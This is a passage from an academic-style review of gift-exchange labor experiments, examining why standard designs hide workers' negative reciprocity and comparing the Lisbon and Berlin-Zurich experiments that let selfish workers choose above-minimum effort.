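| Punishment available | Average effort | Average wage | Joint gain after punishment costs |
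|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.06 | 48.7 | 26.3 |
| Weak, list shown before effort | 0.59 | 32.9 | 10.2 |
| Strong, list shown before effort | 1.30 | 36.0 | 26.8 |
| Weak, list shown after effort | 0.88 | 47.1 | 19.8 |
| Strong, list shown after effort | 0.91 | 35.4 | 16.6 |
| Strong, chosen after seeing effort | 1.12 | 50.0 | 22.5 |

Weak threats announced in advance cut effort by almost half. Aquino and colleagues attribute this mainly to lower wages. Employers who could make threats paid about 16 points less than those who could not, and workers responded with less effort. At any given wage, workers facing weak threats put in about as much effort as workers facing none. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, by contrast, fines reduced effort even when the contracts were equally generous.

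Many employers also designed their threats badly. In 63 per cent of cases with weak punishments, workers still did best by giving zero effort. Some employers penalised an effort of 1 so heavily that the worker might as well do nothing. With strong tokens, 43 per cent of lists had the same flaw, but employers improved with practice. Excluding each subject's first turn in a role, strong threats produced significantly more effort than no threats. By the last turn, they had also raised joint earnings to 35.2 points, compared with 19.4 without punishment. Poor design cannot explain the low effort in the 1997 fines experiment, where the contract simply set a required effort and a penalty for anything below it.

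Punishment chosen after the fact did no better than no punishment, even with strong tokens. In the three-stage game of 1997, however, the same timing transformed workers' behaviour. The strength of the punishment probably does not explain the difference, since each token took 3 points from the worker at Williams and 2.5 in the earlier game. A more promising explanation is that employers in 1997 could also reward workers. They rewarded more often than they punished, and many workers gave more than requested, which they had little reason to do just to avoid punishment. The experiments also differed in other ways, including the greater privacy at Williams, so only a design that offers reward and punishment separately could show whether reward made the difference.

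### What the worker can do in return

Aquino and colleagues found little sign that workers responded to threats with spite, by accepting a penalty to deprive the employer of the benefit of their effort. On average, workers' effort exceeded their best reply, and it fell below it in only 21 of 180 cases under weak threats and 14 of 180 under strong ones.

These counts understate how often workers chose less than their best reply when they could. A worker whose best reply is zero cannot go below it, and this was true in 114 of the 180 cases under weak threats. The 21 cases are therefore about a third of the remaining 66. Under strong threats, the corresponding share is 14 out of 102. Some of these workers lost nothing by their choice, because a threat of exactly 4 points makes efforts of 0 and 1 equally profitable. With a threat of 5, choosing zero reduced the worker's earnings by only one point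 and the employer's by 35.

In the St. Gallen experiments, when the fine or bonus was large enough to make the requested effort worthwhile, about three quarters of workers' choices matched the best reply exactly, and almost none exceeded it. In 19 per cent of cases, the worker chose the minimum effort and lost money by doing so. Gächter and colleagues suggest that these workers may have been punishing employers for an unsatisfactory offer. Confused workers would probably have spread their choices across the scale, but almost all choices were either the best reply or the minimum.

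Such retaliation can cost the worker very little. Suppose the employer requests an effort of 12 and threatens a fine of 80. A worker who chooses 1 saves 77 in effort, pays the fine and ends up only 3 worse off. The employer loses 385 in output and collects 80, a net loss of 305. If the request is 8, the same choice costs the worker 31 and the employer 165. Retaliating is easier when the worker loses little by it, but it is also weaker evidence of anger, since a worker who gives up only 3 may not have thought much about the choice.

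In *Reciprocity and the Effectiveness of Optimal Agency Contracts* (2009), some workers punished firms that offered the contract standard theory recommends, either by refusing it or by accepting it and reducing their effort. In later rounds, firms earned about as much from contracts that relied on gift exchange as from the recommended contract, and began to offer them more often.

In all these designs, a worker can hurt an employer only by refusing the contract or withholding effort, and withholding effort costs the worker money only if an incentive has made effort profitable. In the three-stage game, the employer can take income directly from the worker after seeing what the worker has done. A worker who gives an effort of 6 for a poor wage and then loses 10 tokens in the third stage cannot respond.

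## Why the standard game hides negative reciprocity, and why few experiments looked for it

Without a fine or a bonus, a worker in the gift-exchange game has even less scope for revenge. Withholding effort still hurts the employer, but it costs the worker nothing, so it doesn't count as negative reciprocity. Workers' effort in the standard game therefore cannot reveal their anger.

### Three workers and one low wage

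In the Vienna game, the effort that costs the worker least also earns the employer least. Suppose three workers each accept a wage of 35. Anna cares only about her own earnings. Boris likes to repay generosity but sees none here, and he bears the employer no ill will. Clara resents the offer and would pay to make the employer regret it. All three choose the minimum effort, 0.1. Each worker earns 5 schillings plus the commission, and each employer earns 9.1.

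At a wage of 90, Boris and Clara might both give an effort of 0.5 while Anna stays at 0.1. High wages can thus separate selfish workers from reciprocal ones, but not Boris from Clara. To separate those two, an experimenter would have to give workers a more harmful option, such as an effort of zero that costs the worker 2 schillings and leaves the employer with nothing.

| Worker | Effort at a wage of 90 | Effort at a wage of 35 | Effort at 35 if zero were allowed at a cost of 2 |
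|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (selfish) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Boris (rewards only) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Clara (rewards and punishes) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

The definition of a reciprocal worker that Fehr and colleagues used in 1998 covers both Boris and Clara, and an experimenter cannot tell from the effort data which type is more common. Silva (2002) makes a similar point in *Economia Experimental*, a master's dissertation at the Technical University of Lisbon. A worker may well intend the minimum effort as a penalty, but a purely selfish worker would choose it too, so it is not evidence of a willingness to sacrifice anything.

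Statistical analysis does not solve this problem. The line that Fehr and colleagues fitted to the Vienna data rises above the minimum effort of 0.1 at a wage of about 53. If it continues downwards at the same slope, it implies an effort of roughly −0.1 at a wage of 30. It falls below the minimum only because the method assumes that the relationship seen at higher wages continues at wages where nearly everyone chose 0.1. Boris and Clara would produce the same line, so the negative number cannot show whether workers would have taken revenge if they could.

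### Mistakes that look like kindness

The floor also distorts the evidence for reward. Some subjects misread the payoffs, lose concentration or press the wrong key. A worker whose best reply is 0.1 can only err upwards, and every such error looks like a gift to the employer.

Suppose no worker cares about reciprocity at all. In 80 per cent of cases workers choose 0.1, and in the other 20 per cent they pick one of the ten effort levels at random. The random choices average 0.55, so mean effort is

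0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.19

This is nearly double the selfish prediction. An employer who pays 30 would earn about 18 schillings on average instead of 9.6, and an experimenter who looked only at averages might conclude that workers were generous. If the best reply were instead 0.5 on a scale from 0.1 to 0.9, the same random choices would still average 0.5.

Silva notes that economists had already raised this objection to public goods experiments, where the selfish prediction is to contribute nothing, so any mistake looks like cooperation. Pereira, Silva and Silva (2006) argue in *Positive and negative reciprocity in the labor market*, the published version of the Lisbon research, that traditional gift-exchange experiments could not separate positive reciprocity from one-sided errors.

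That is too strong, because random error alone does not make effort rise with the wage. In the example above, mean effort is 0.19 at wages of both 30 and 100. Mean effort is also unrelated to the wage if workers make cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones, as in the models of noisy choice that Engelmann and Ortmann mention. In a common version, the probability of choosing effort *e* is proportional to exp(−λc(*e*)), where c(*e*) is the cost of effort and λ measures how carefully people choose. The wage does not appear in the expression because a worker receives it regardless of effort. With λ = 1 and the Vienna costs, about two thirds of choices would be at the minimum and mean effort would be about 0.15, whatever the employer paid.

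The low-wage deals in Vienna give a rough limit on how much mistakes could have raised effort. At wages below 50, workers chose 0.1 in 26 of 32 deals and 0.2 in four more. Even if they gave full effort in the other two, the average was at most 0.17. If all effort above the minimum of 0.1 in these deals was a mistake, and workers were equally careless at higher wages, mistakes would add at most 0.07 to mean effort. At the average wage of 74, the fitted line is about 0.2 above the minimum, so mistakes could explain only about a third of this gap. In the two-stage game from 1997, effort averaged 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 10. About three quarters of all choices would have had to be random for mistakes alone to produce that average.

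This reply assumes that workers are no more careless at high wages than at low ones. Someone who earns 60 schillings in a round may care less about losing five of them than someone who earns 10, so mistakes could grow with the wage and look like reciprocity. The Moscow results only partly fit this idea. When Fehr and colleagues made every mistake ten times as expensive, effort fell at high wages, as expected if some of it had been due to carelessness. But effort rose slightly at low wages, which carelessness cannot explain.

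Effort also rises less regularly with the wage than a single fitted line implies. When Pereira and colleagues repeated the traditional design, effort rose with the wage for mid-range offers, but they found no significant relationship among high offers or among low ones. For low offers, this may be because workers already at minimum effort cannot reduce it further in response to a still lower wage.

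One-sided errors therefore inflate estimates of how much workers give, but they poorly explain why workers give more when the wage is higher. Moving the selfish prediction away from the edge also doesn't always bring people closer to it. Engelmann and Ortmann cite a review of public-goods experiments in which Susan Laury and Charles Holt found no persuasive evidence that it does.

### Refusing the job

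Workers in Vienna had one way to hurt an employer at their own expense, which was to turn down the offer. In principle, this makes the game a test of negative as well as positive reciprocity, but refusal was all-or-nothing and often ineffective.

Refusing a wage offer is an expensive way to hurt the employer. A worker who accepts a wage of 40 and gives minimum effort earns 14 schillings, including the commission, and the employer earns 8.6. By refusing, the worker gives up 14 schillings to deprive the employer of 8.6. At any wage above about 35, the worker gives up more than the employer loses. In the ultimatum game, by contrast, rejecting a low offer costs the proposer far more than the responder. Refusal is also all or nothing, so a worker who is only mildly annoyed cannot choose a smaller penalty.

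Competition for jobs made negative reciprocity even harder to see. Fehr and Gächter point out that in markets where the experimenter fixes effort, reciprocal workers know that selfish workers will take a low wage. They cannot punish the employer by refusing it, so they accept low wages too. Silva adds that workers rarely refused offers even in experiments with as many jobs as workers.

Silva also objects that workers can respond to a bad offer through two separate decisions, whether to accept it and how much effort to make. A resentful worker may prefer to take the money and do as little as possible, which hurts the employer and pays better than refusing. Some workers therefore choose minimum effort instead of refusal, the only response that would have revealed their resentment. For this reason, Silva removed the right to refuse from the Lisbon experiment and studied effort alone.

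Refusals can still be informative when each employer faces a single worker and has more to lose, as in one of Engelmann and Ortmann's treatments. Effort ran from 1.0 to 3.0. The worker received the stated wage at an effort of 1.0 and one and a half times that wage at any higher effort, so the best reply to almost every offer was 1.2, one step above the minimum. An angry worker could refuse the offer or accept it and choose 1.0. The table shows what each response cost the worker and the employer, compared with accepting the offer and choosing 1.2.

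| Wage | Refusing: cost to worker | Refusing: loss to employer | Minimum effort: cost to worker | Minimum effort: loss to employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5 | 55.5 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| 11 | 15.5 | 43.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 21 | 30.5 | 28.5 | 9.5 | −0.5 |

At a wage of 21, minimum effort would even have benefited the employer slightly, because the employer would have saved more on pay than it lost in output. Refusal did far more damage, and workers turned down 16 of 72 offers, or 22 per cent, but never chose the minimum effort. Refused offers averaged about 7, and accepted offers averaged 27.5. At a wage of 7, refusing cost the worker 9.5 and the employer 49.5.

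In Engelmann and Ortmann's other treatments, where workers had more room to retaliate through effort, workers refused only 6 per cent of offers. This is consistent with workers using whichever form of punishment is available. But the treatment with many refusals had only two sessions, and employers in it also offered lower wages, so the lack of other ways to retaliate was not the only difference.

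Refusals also alter the effort data. A worker who turns down an offer never chooses an effort, so the average at low wages comes only from workers who accepted. Effort relative to the best reply was almost one step higher on the scale in the treatment with many refusals than in the others. Engelmann and Ortmann think this is probably because workers had so little room to punish through effort that they refused offers instead. An analyst who left out the refusals would have seen mostly selfish workers and a few generous ones.

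### When a low wage counts as an insult

Workers need a provocation to retaliate, and the standard game provides few clear ones. In the Vienna experiments, even an employer who paid the lowest wage left the worker no worse off than without a job, so the employer withheld a gift but took nothing from the worker.

Workers may still resent the offer. Silva argues that reciprocity requires a standard of fairness for judging others' actions, but an experimenter cannot observe that standard. A wage of 50 may seem unfair to one worker and acceptable to another, so a weak response to low wages could mean either that workers do not retaliate or that they do not feel wronged.

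Workers' knowledge of other offers may matter too. Silva describes an experiment in which Fehr, Kirchler and colleagues compared an auction, where everyone could see all the wage offers, with private bargaining between one employer and one worker. In private bargaining, workers gave more effort at low wages and less at high wages than in the auction. Silva suggests that public offers make it easier to judge an employer's intentions. The same low wage may offend a worker less when they cannot see that others are getting more.

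A leader who can take something away sends a clearer signal. *The Moonlighting Game* (Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner, 1999) describes an experiment designed to give the leader this option: the leader can either give money to the follower or take it. An employer who can only choose between higher and lower wages has no equivalent option.

Employers in the standard game also made few low offers. Only 32 of the 213 deals in Vienna, or 15 per cent, were at wages below 50. Silva remarks that high wages gave workers few occasions for negative reciprocity. Even without a minimum effort level, the experimenters would have had few cases of possible retaliation to study.

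### The question was about wages

Economists built the game to explain high wages. Fehr and Falk (1999), in *Wage rigidity in a competitive incomplete contract market*, asked whether workers offer to work for less when there is unemployment, and whether employers take advantage of such offers.

According to Fehr and Gächter, the double auction in that study had eight employers and twelve workers, and the market-clearing wage was 20. When the experimenter fixed effort, employers accepted workers' low bids and wages stayed close to 20. When workers chose their own effort, they still offered to work for less, but employers were very reluctant to accept these offers. From the fourth round on, wages moved even further from the market-clearing level.

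Fehr and Gächter write that a reciprocal worker can punish a firm by choosing low effort after signing the contract, and that firms pay generously because they expect this. But choosing low effort costs the worker nothing, so it is not negative reciprocity by their own definition.

The distinction hardly matters for a theory of wages. An employer considering a pay cut wants to know whether effort will fall. It makes little difference to profits whether workers cut their effort because they are no longer grateful or because they are angry, as long as the lowest possible effort is the same in both cases. The standard design could therefore answer the researchers' question without measuring retaliation. This is an inference from the questions they asked, since none of the passages cited here gives it as a reason for leaving retaliation out.

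The simplicity of the design probably helped too. The selfish prediction is the minimum effort at every wage, so any higher effort conflicts with it. Later experimenters had a reason to keep the game's payoffs, since this let them compare results, but it also kept the selfish prediction at the minimum, so workers could not choose less effort than predicted. The Pittsburgh experiment used the effort costs from Vienna. Silva also used them in one treatment, on the principle that a new experiment should first reproduce earlier ones.

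### Ultimatum games and fines for free riders

Economists who wanted to study retaliation could already use the ultimatum game. Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze had published their work on it in 1982, eleven years before the first Vienna results. In that game, every rejection of a positive offer is visible and costs the responder money.

The ultimatum game has the opposite problem to the gift-exchange game, because it cannot reveal positive reciprocity. A responder who is grateful for half the money accepts, and so does a selfish one. A selfish responder's mistakes are also all rejections, which look like punishment. As with gift exchange, though, mistakes alone don't explain the pattern, because random mistakes would not make people reject low offers so much more often than high ones.

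In 2000, Fehr and Gächter knew of only one exception to the usual pattern of rejections. Joseph Henrich had found that the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon very rarely rejected offers. Researchers had also begun to look for biological correlates of rejection, and Terence Burnham found that men who rejected unfair offers had higher testosterone levels than men who accepted them.

Public-goods experiments went further by removing an ambiguity they had at first shared with the gift-exchange game. In the version that Fehr and Gächter describe, each of four group members receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each member, including those who contributed nothing. If everyone contributes everything, each earns 32. If one member keeps all 20 tokens while the others contribute all of theirs, that member earns 44 and the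 others earn 24 each.

A selfish member contributes nothing. A reciprocal member who sees others free riding may also stop contributing in order to hurt them. Fehr and Gächter point out that the two then behave the same way, as Anna and Clara do at a wage of 35.

They resolved the ambiguity by letting members punish each other. After seeing what everyone had contributed, a member could pay 1 token to reduce another member's income by 3. A selfish person would never do this, at least among people who will not meet again. In one version, 24 subjects formed new groups in each of six rounds, and nobody met the same person twice. In another, the same four people stayed together for ten rounds.

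Members punished free riders in both versions, and punished them more the further a free rider's contribution fell below the others' average. The pattern was almost the same whether or not the punisher could hope to benefit later. In questionnaires, subjects described resentment and an impulse to punish. Without punishment, 79 per cent of the subjects in changing groups contributed nothing in the sixth round. With punishment, contributions in changing groups stayed fairly high, and in fixed groups they reached 90 per cent of the tokens in the final round.

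In the public-goods games, retaliation could not be seen in the contributions, but it became obvious once players could pay separately to punish each other. Gift-exchange games could hide workers' retaliation in the same way, but the public-goods results do not establish this. Free riders are the punishers' equals and have broken a shared norm, whereas an employer who offers a low wage has more power than the worker and has usually broken no rule.

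The three-stage game of 1997 brought costly punishment into an employment experiment, but only employers could use it. Silva criticises the game for letting employers reward or punish through a single decision, while workers could only give more than the minimum or refuse the job.

### Losses and scruples

Experimenters describe some practical difficulties in studying retaliation. Retaliation destroys money and can leave a subject with negative earnings, and experimenters can hardly send people home in debt. Abbink and colleagues therefore ruled out any choice that would make either player's final earnings negative, and capped what the leader could take so that the follower could always respond.

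Silva faced the same problem in Lisbon, where taking a job cost the worker 20 and the harshest retaliation cost another 2. At a wage of 20, a worker who retaliated would have lost money. Silva set the lowest wage at 23, so even a worker who chose the harshest retaliation would earn 1.

Fehr and Falk once reversed the usual effort costs, so that full effort was free and the minimum effort cost 18. According to Silva, they did not explain what happened when a worker on the lowest wage retaliated, and such a worker might have ended the round with a loss. If subjects avoid losses for their own sake, retaliation will look rarer than it would be among people who could retaliate without making a loss.

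Experimenters have also taken care over wording. Abbink and colleagues avoided terms such as "take" and "punish" in their instructions and described actions as increasing or decreasing a credit, since loaded words might have suggested to subjects that they ought to retaliate. The need for such precautions makes punishment harder to study well, but they take little effort and did not prevent these experiments.

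A lack of hostile leaders is harder to overcome. Even when Abbink and colleagues allowed leaders to take money, most did not, and 60 pairs of subjects produced only 11 cases of taking to analyze. An experimenter who wants to observe retaliation therefore has to recruit many more pairs than the number of provocations needed.

Ethical scruples about inviting people to harm one another may also have discouraged experiments on retaliation, but this is conjecture, and there is good reason to doubt that they mattered much. Economists ran many ultimatum games during the same years, and Fehr and Gächter themselves let subjects fine each other. Both kinds of experiment used small sums and anonymous participants.

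### How far the claim of neglect holds

Laboratory research as a whole has not neglected punishment. *Towards an understanding of the relative strengths of positive and negative reciprocity* (Al-Ubaydli, Gneezy and colleagues, 2010) describes the literature on reward, punishment and reciprocity as large. It also cites a broad 2001 survey by the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues, who concluded that bad events affect people more strongly than good ones and found no area of research that consistently showed the opposite.

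Economists sometimes studied the two kinds of reciprocity together. Cox and Deck, in *On the Nature of Reciprocal Motives*, used data from 692 subjects in 11 treatments to test for both in two-person games. Positive reciprocity depended on social distance but not on the money at stake, while negative reciprocity depended on the wider context of the decision. If context matters that much, evidence from ultimatum games may not predict what workers would do to a mean employer.

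The claim that few experiments looked for negative reciprocity fits employment games better, though there are exceptions. In Fehr and Falk's game with reversed costs, workers lost money by giving less than full effort, so a selfish worker would have given full effort at every wage. Silva reports that effort still rose with the wage and that employers still paid more than the minimum. Fehr and Falk, two of the economists most closely associated with gift exchange, published this evidence of costly retaliation by workers in 1999. But a selfish worker in the reversed game would choose the maximum effort, rather than the minimum as in the standard game. Workers therefore could not reward a good employer with extra effort, and any mistake they made looked like retaliation because it could only lower effort.

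In 1999, Abbink and colleagues described the same division in the wider literature, where existing studies examined either positive or negative reciprocity. Comparing results across these studies is risky because the stakes, the subjects and the price of hurting or helping someone all differ. A worker who gives up 6 schillings to help an employer and a responder who gives up 20 to punish a proposer are not facing comparable choices.

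Around 2000, very few employment experiments had a single effort scale on which the same worker could pay to reward a generous employer or to harm a mean one. Engelmann and Ortmann ran theirs in Berlin and Zurich between July 2000 and June 2001, and Silva's sessions took place in Lisbon on 7 and 8 June 2001.

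## Experiments in which a selfish worker chooses more than the minimum effort

Both teams gave workers a selfish reason to choose more than the minimum effort. The Lisbon team changed what effort costs the worker, while Engelmann and Ortmann made the worker's pay rise with effort. A worker who chose less than the most profitable effort therefore gave up money to hurt the employer.

### A cost curve with its lowest point in the middle

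Pereira and colleagues (2006) ran three treatments with 48 students each. Half the students played employers and half played workers for twelve rounds, and no pair met twice. Workers could not refuse an offer, so each treatment produced 288 deals.

Silva describes the design in full. In the replication treatment, the employer earned (120 − w) × e and the worker earned w − 20 − c(e), with the effort costs from Vienna. A control treatment left out the effort decision. The interior treatment kept the payoff formulas but used new effort costs, which were lowest at an effort of 0.5.

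| Effort | Cost in the replication | Cost in the interior treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 3.5 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 5.2 |
| 0.9 | 15 | 7.1 |
| 1.0 | 18 | not available |

With the new costs, a selfish worker would choose an effort of 0.5 at every wage. A selfish employer would therefore offer the lowest permitted wage, 23, and earn 48.5, while the worker would earn 2. The worker can choose more or less effort than predicted, but the employer can still depart from the prediction only by paying more.

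Working less costs a worker more, which may seem odd. Silva suggests thinking of the extra cost as a fine for doing less than the agreed effort. The instructions did not mention a fine or an agreement, because a stated obligation might have made workers less inclined to reciprocate.

Punishing an employer was much cheaper than rewarding one. At a wage of 40, a worker who cut effort from 0.5 to 0.1 gave up 1 unit and cost the employer 32, while a worker who raised it from 0.5 to 0.9 gave up 6.1 units to bring the employer the same 32. Each unit was worth 2 escudos, so even the harshest punishment cost a worker only about one euro cent. Silva made the costs unequal to see whether workers would still reward employers when punishing them was cheaper. The design followed the economist Vernon Smith's view that negative reciprocity acts like a police officer, punishing people who fail to return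 a favour.

### Rewards and punishments in Lisbon

In the replication, workers chose more than the minimum effort in 258 of 288 deals, and their average effort was 0.46. Effort rose significantly with the wage for 18 of the 24 workers.

In the interior treatment, workers chose the best reply in 145 deals (50 per cent), less in 90 (31 per cent) and more in 53 (18 per cent). Effort still rose with the wage, but by about 0.04 for every 10 additional units of wage, compared with 0.09 in the replication. The relationship was significant for 12 of the 24 workers, and two workers chose 0.5 every time. On the fitted line, effort passes 0.5 at a wage of about 59. Employers offered 41 on average, and most offers were in the range where workers tended to punish.

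Silva warns against comparing the 90 punishments with the 53 rewards, because punishing and rewarding cost different amounts. Comparing rewards across the two treatments is safer, since the cost of rewarding hardly changed. Choosing effort four steps above the best reply cost a worker 6 units in the replication and 6.1 in the interior treatment. Yet workers went above the best reply in 90 per cent of deals in the replication and 18 per cent in the interior treatment.

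Silva argues that the smaller departures from the selfish prediction support the view that one-sided errors had inflated earlier evidence of reciprocity. But errors can explain only a little of the change. Workers in the replication who received offers below 30 chose an average effort of 0.125, so few of them can have been careless. Lower wages explain more of the change. Offers in the interior treatment soon fell to about 40, while the most common offers in the replication were in the sixties. But even in the first round of the interior treatment, when the average offer was 57.5, average effort was only 0.48.

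Another possibility is that workers have some idea of how much effort a given wage deserves. In the replication, wages in the sixties brought an average effort of 0.49. The fitted line for the interior treatment gives almost the same effort, 0.50, at a wage of 60. In the replication this effort was a gift that cost the worker about 6 units, but in the interior treatment it was also the selfish choice. Workers there who wanted to give the effort the wage deserved, rather than add a gift to the selfish choice, would have had no reason to do more.

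Silva makes a related point about employers. An effort of 0.5 was a reward in the replication but a selfish reply in the interior treatment, so employers in the interior treatment who offered high wages and received about 0.5 had little reason to keep paying well. They earned most from low offers, and they cut their wages after the first rounds. Over the whole treatment, employers averaged 33.7 per round, against a selfish prediction of 48.5, and workers averaged 19.1, against a prediction of 2. Their combined earnings were only 5 per cent above the prediction, compared with about six times the prediction in the replication.

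### Pay that rises with effort

Engelmann and Ortmann let the worker choose an effort from 1.0 to 3.0 in steps of 0.2. In their main treatments, the employer offered a base wage w, and the worker's pay rose with effort until it reached one and a half times that wage:

- worker's earnings = w × m(e) − c(e)
- employer's earnings = v × e − w × m(e)

Here m(e) is 1 + (e − 1)/2 for efforts up to 2.0 and 1.5 for higher efforts. The constant v is 50 in some treatments and 80 in others.

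Each step in effort up to 2.0 therefore raises the worker's pay by a tenth of the base wage. The first five steps cost the worker 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. At a wage of 21, each step adds 2.1 to pay, so a selfish worker takes the first four and stops at 1.8. The fifth step is worthwhile only at wages above 30. Beyond 2.0, pay stops rising, so any additional effort is a gift.

| Wage | Worker's best reply | Worker earns | Employer earns, v = 50 | Employer earns, v = 80 |
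|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 41.0 | 71.0 |
| 11 | 1.4 | 11.2 | 56.8 | 98.8 |
| 21 | 1.8 | 23.4 | 60.6 | 114.6 |
| 31 | 2.0 | 37.5 | 53.5 | 113.5 |
| 60 | 2.0 | 81.0 | 10.0 | 70.0 |

A selfish employer who expects a selfish worker offers a wage of 21. At a wage of 20, the worker earns the same from an effort of 1.4, 1.6 or 1.8, so offering 20 is slightly better for the employer if the worker chooses 1.8. If both are selfish, the predicted wage is therefore 20 or 21 and the predicted effort is 1.8.

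In this design, even selfish workers give more effort when the wage is higher, so a positive relationship between wage and effort no longer indicates reciprocity. Only effort above what a selfish worker would choose at the same wage does. At wages below 10, the selfish worker's best reply is the minimum effort, so workers can punish these offers only by refusing them.

Engelmann and Ortmann ran 13 sessions with 12 subjects each. Every employer met each of the six workers once, in an order that prevented anyone from influencing a future partner through other players. Some sessions used the labels "employer" and "worker", and others used "participant X" and "participant Y". Effort was worth more to the employer in the sessions with v = 80, where the highest efforts also cost the worker slightly less. Two further sessions used the near-corner treatment, in which the best reply was almost always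 1.2.

All subjects had an on-screen calculator that showed both players' earnings for any wage and effort. Workers used it in nearly every round and made about ten calculations each time. Engelmann and Ortmann suspect that the calculator reduced gift exchange, as payoff tables had done in the American experiments.

### What workers chose in Berlin and Zurich

The counts below come from Engelmann and Ortmann's working paper of December 2002.

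| Treatment | Below best reply | At best reply | Above best reply | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording, v = 50 | 23 | 70 | 9 | 6 |
| Neutral wording, v = 80 | 22 | 32 | 10 | 8 |
| Employer and worker, v = 50 | 44 | 80 | 13 | 7 |
| Employer and worker, v = 80 | 15 | 48 | 7 | 2 |
| Near-corner | 0 | 49 | 7 | 16 |
| All treatments | 104 (22%) | 279 (60%) | 46 (10%) | 39 (8%) |

Workers mostly chose the effort level that paid them the most. When they did not, they were more than twice as likely to choose a lower level as a higher one.

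Some employers tried hard to start a gift exchange. When the value of effort, v, was 80 and the experiment used the words "employer" and "worker", the average wage was 51, compared with 32 when v was 50. Neither the higher v nor the wording alone had a significant effect on wages. Workers did not repay these employers. The best reply to a wage of 51 is an effort of 2.0, but average effort in this treatment was 1.84, and workers exceeded the best reply in only 7 of 72 cases.

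A high cost of rewarding the employer cannot explain this. In that treatment, each of the first two steps above 2.0 cost the worker 3 and brought the employer 16, more than 5 for every 1 the worker gave up. Workers in Vienna had no better terms at the average wage of 74, yet they gave a good deal more than they had to. It seems more likely that workers in Berlin and Zurich felt they had already done their part, since a worker at 2.0 was supplying twice the minimum effort and the employer was paying extra for it. The calculator may also have contributed by showing workers what any further gift would cost them.

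### The price of punishment

Engelmann and Ortmann note that punishing an employer was cheap for workers on low wages. At a wage of 21 with v = 50, a worker who chooses the best reply, an effort of 1.8, earns 23.4 and the employer earns 60.6. If the worker drops to 1.0, pay falls from 29.4 to 21, but the worker saves 6 in effort costs and so loses 2.4. The employer loses 40 in output and saves 8.4 in pay, a net loss of 31.6. In Berlin, where a unit was worth a tenth of a mark, these losses came to 0.24 marks for the worker and 3.16 marks for the employer.

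The same calculation gives the price of every other choice at this wage:

| Choice | Cost to worker | Effect on employer | Effect per unit the worker gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the offer | 23.4 | −60.6 | −2.6 |
| Effort 1.0 | 2.4 | −31.6 | −13 |
| Effort 1.4 | 0.2 | −15.8 | −79 |
| Effort 1.6 | 0.1 | −7.9 | −79 |
| Effort 1.8 (best reply) | 0 | 0 | – |
| Effort 2.0 | 0.9 | +7.9 | +8.8 |
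| Effort 2.4 | 7.9 | +27.9 | +3.5 |
| Effort 3.0 | 21.9 | +57.9 | +2.6 |

Lowering effort by one step costs the worker a ninth as much as raising it by one step, although both change the employer's earnings by the same amount. Even a worker who wanted to punish and to reward equally would therefore punish more often.

Punishing the employer costs the worker more as wages rise. At a wage of 11, cutting effort from the best reply to 1.0 costs the worker 0.2 and the employer 17.8. At a wage of 31, it costs the worker 6.5 and the employer 34.5. Workers who cared about this cost as well as fairness would therefore punish less at higher wages both because the wage is fairer and because punishing costs them more, and the experiment cannot separate these two reasons.

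### Could the punishments be mistakes?

Engelmann and Ortmann argue that errors cannot account for the low efforts, because the best reply is never above 2.0, the middle of the scale, so a worker who chose at random would usually choose too much effort. This is true only at wages below 30. Above 30, where many of the offers were, the best reply is exactly 2.0, so random choices would be too high as often as too low.

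The argument also assumes that workers are as likely to make a costly mistake as one that costs little. In the noisy-choice model, less costly mistakes are more common, and here the least costly mistake is to choose too little effort. If λ is 1, as in the Vienna example, and the cost of a choice includes any lost pay, selfish workers at a wage of 21 would make 59 per cent of their choices below the best reply and 12 per cent above it. At a wage of 41, the shares would be 27 and 4 per cent. Selfish workers who were merely careless would therefore seem to punish low wages and to do so less as wages rose. In the data, excess effort rose by 0.07 for every 10 units of wage, about a third of a step, and was rarely positive. Carelessness could explain some of that rise.

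Much of the punishment nevertheless seems to have been deliberate. Workers had checked their earnings on the calculator, so those who gave up a tenth of a unit to cost the employer eight probably understood the consequences. The refusals are stronger evidence because they were expensive. In each of the four main treatments, the average offer workers refused was less than half the average offer they accepted. When v was 50, a worker who refused a wage of 11 gave up 11.2 to deprive the employer of 56.8, which is hard to explain as a mistake.

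The Lisbon data hold up better against the same objection. Downward mistakes cost workers little there too. Workers chose 0.5 half the time, and a noisy-choice model matched to that rate predicts 49 per cent of choices below 0.5 and less than 1 per cent above, but workers went above it in 18 per cent of deals. Effort also rose with the wage, which mistakes would not cause, because the best reply was the same at every wage. Mistakes may have inflated the count of 90 punishments, but they cannot explain the whole pattern.

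### Two readings of similar results

The two experiments produced similar distributions. The figures for Berlin and Zurich leave out the near-corner treatment.

| Workers' choices | Lisbon, interior treatment | Berlin and Zurich, main treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Below best reply | 31% | 26% |
| At best reply | 50% | 58% |
| Above best reply | 18% | 10% |
| Refused | not possible | 6% |

In a 2002 working paper, Pereira and colleagues concluded that positive reciprocity survives even in a treatment that favours selfish behaviour. Engelmann and Ortmann called this a "curious interpretation" because the Lisbon workers had punished nearly twice as often as they rewarded. Engelmann and Ortmann concluded that their own results showed little evidence of positive reciprocity and substantial evidence of negative reciprocity.

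The teams disagree mainly about what reciprocity has to achieve. Pereira and colleagues asked whether workers would still reward employers at all, and in 53 deals they did. Engelmann and Ortmann asked whether workers reward employers enough to make high wages profitable. In their sessions with v = 50, each extra unit of wage above 20 reduced the employer's earnings by about 0.4 to 0.6. High wages were not profitable in Lisbon either, so both experiments count against the gift-exchange account on this question. The Lisbon article published in 2006 reports significant positive and negative reciprocity, but also smaller departures from the selfish prediction.

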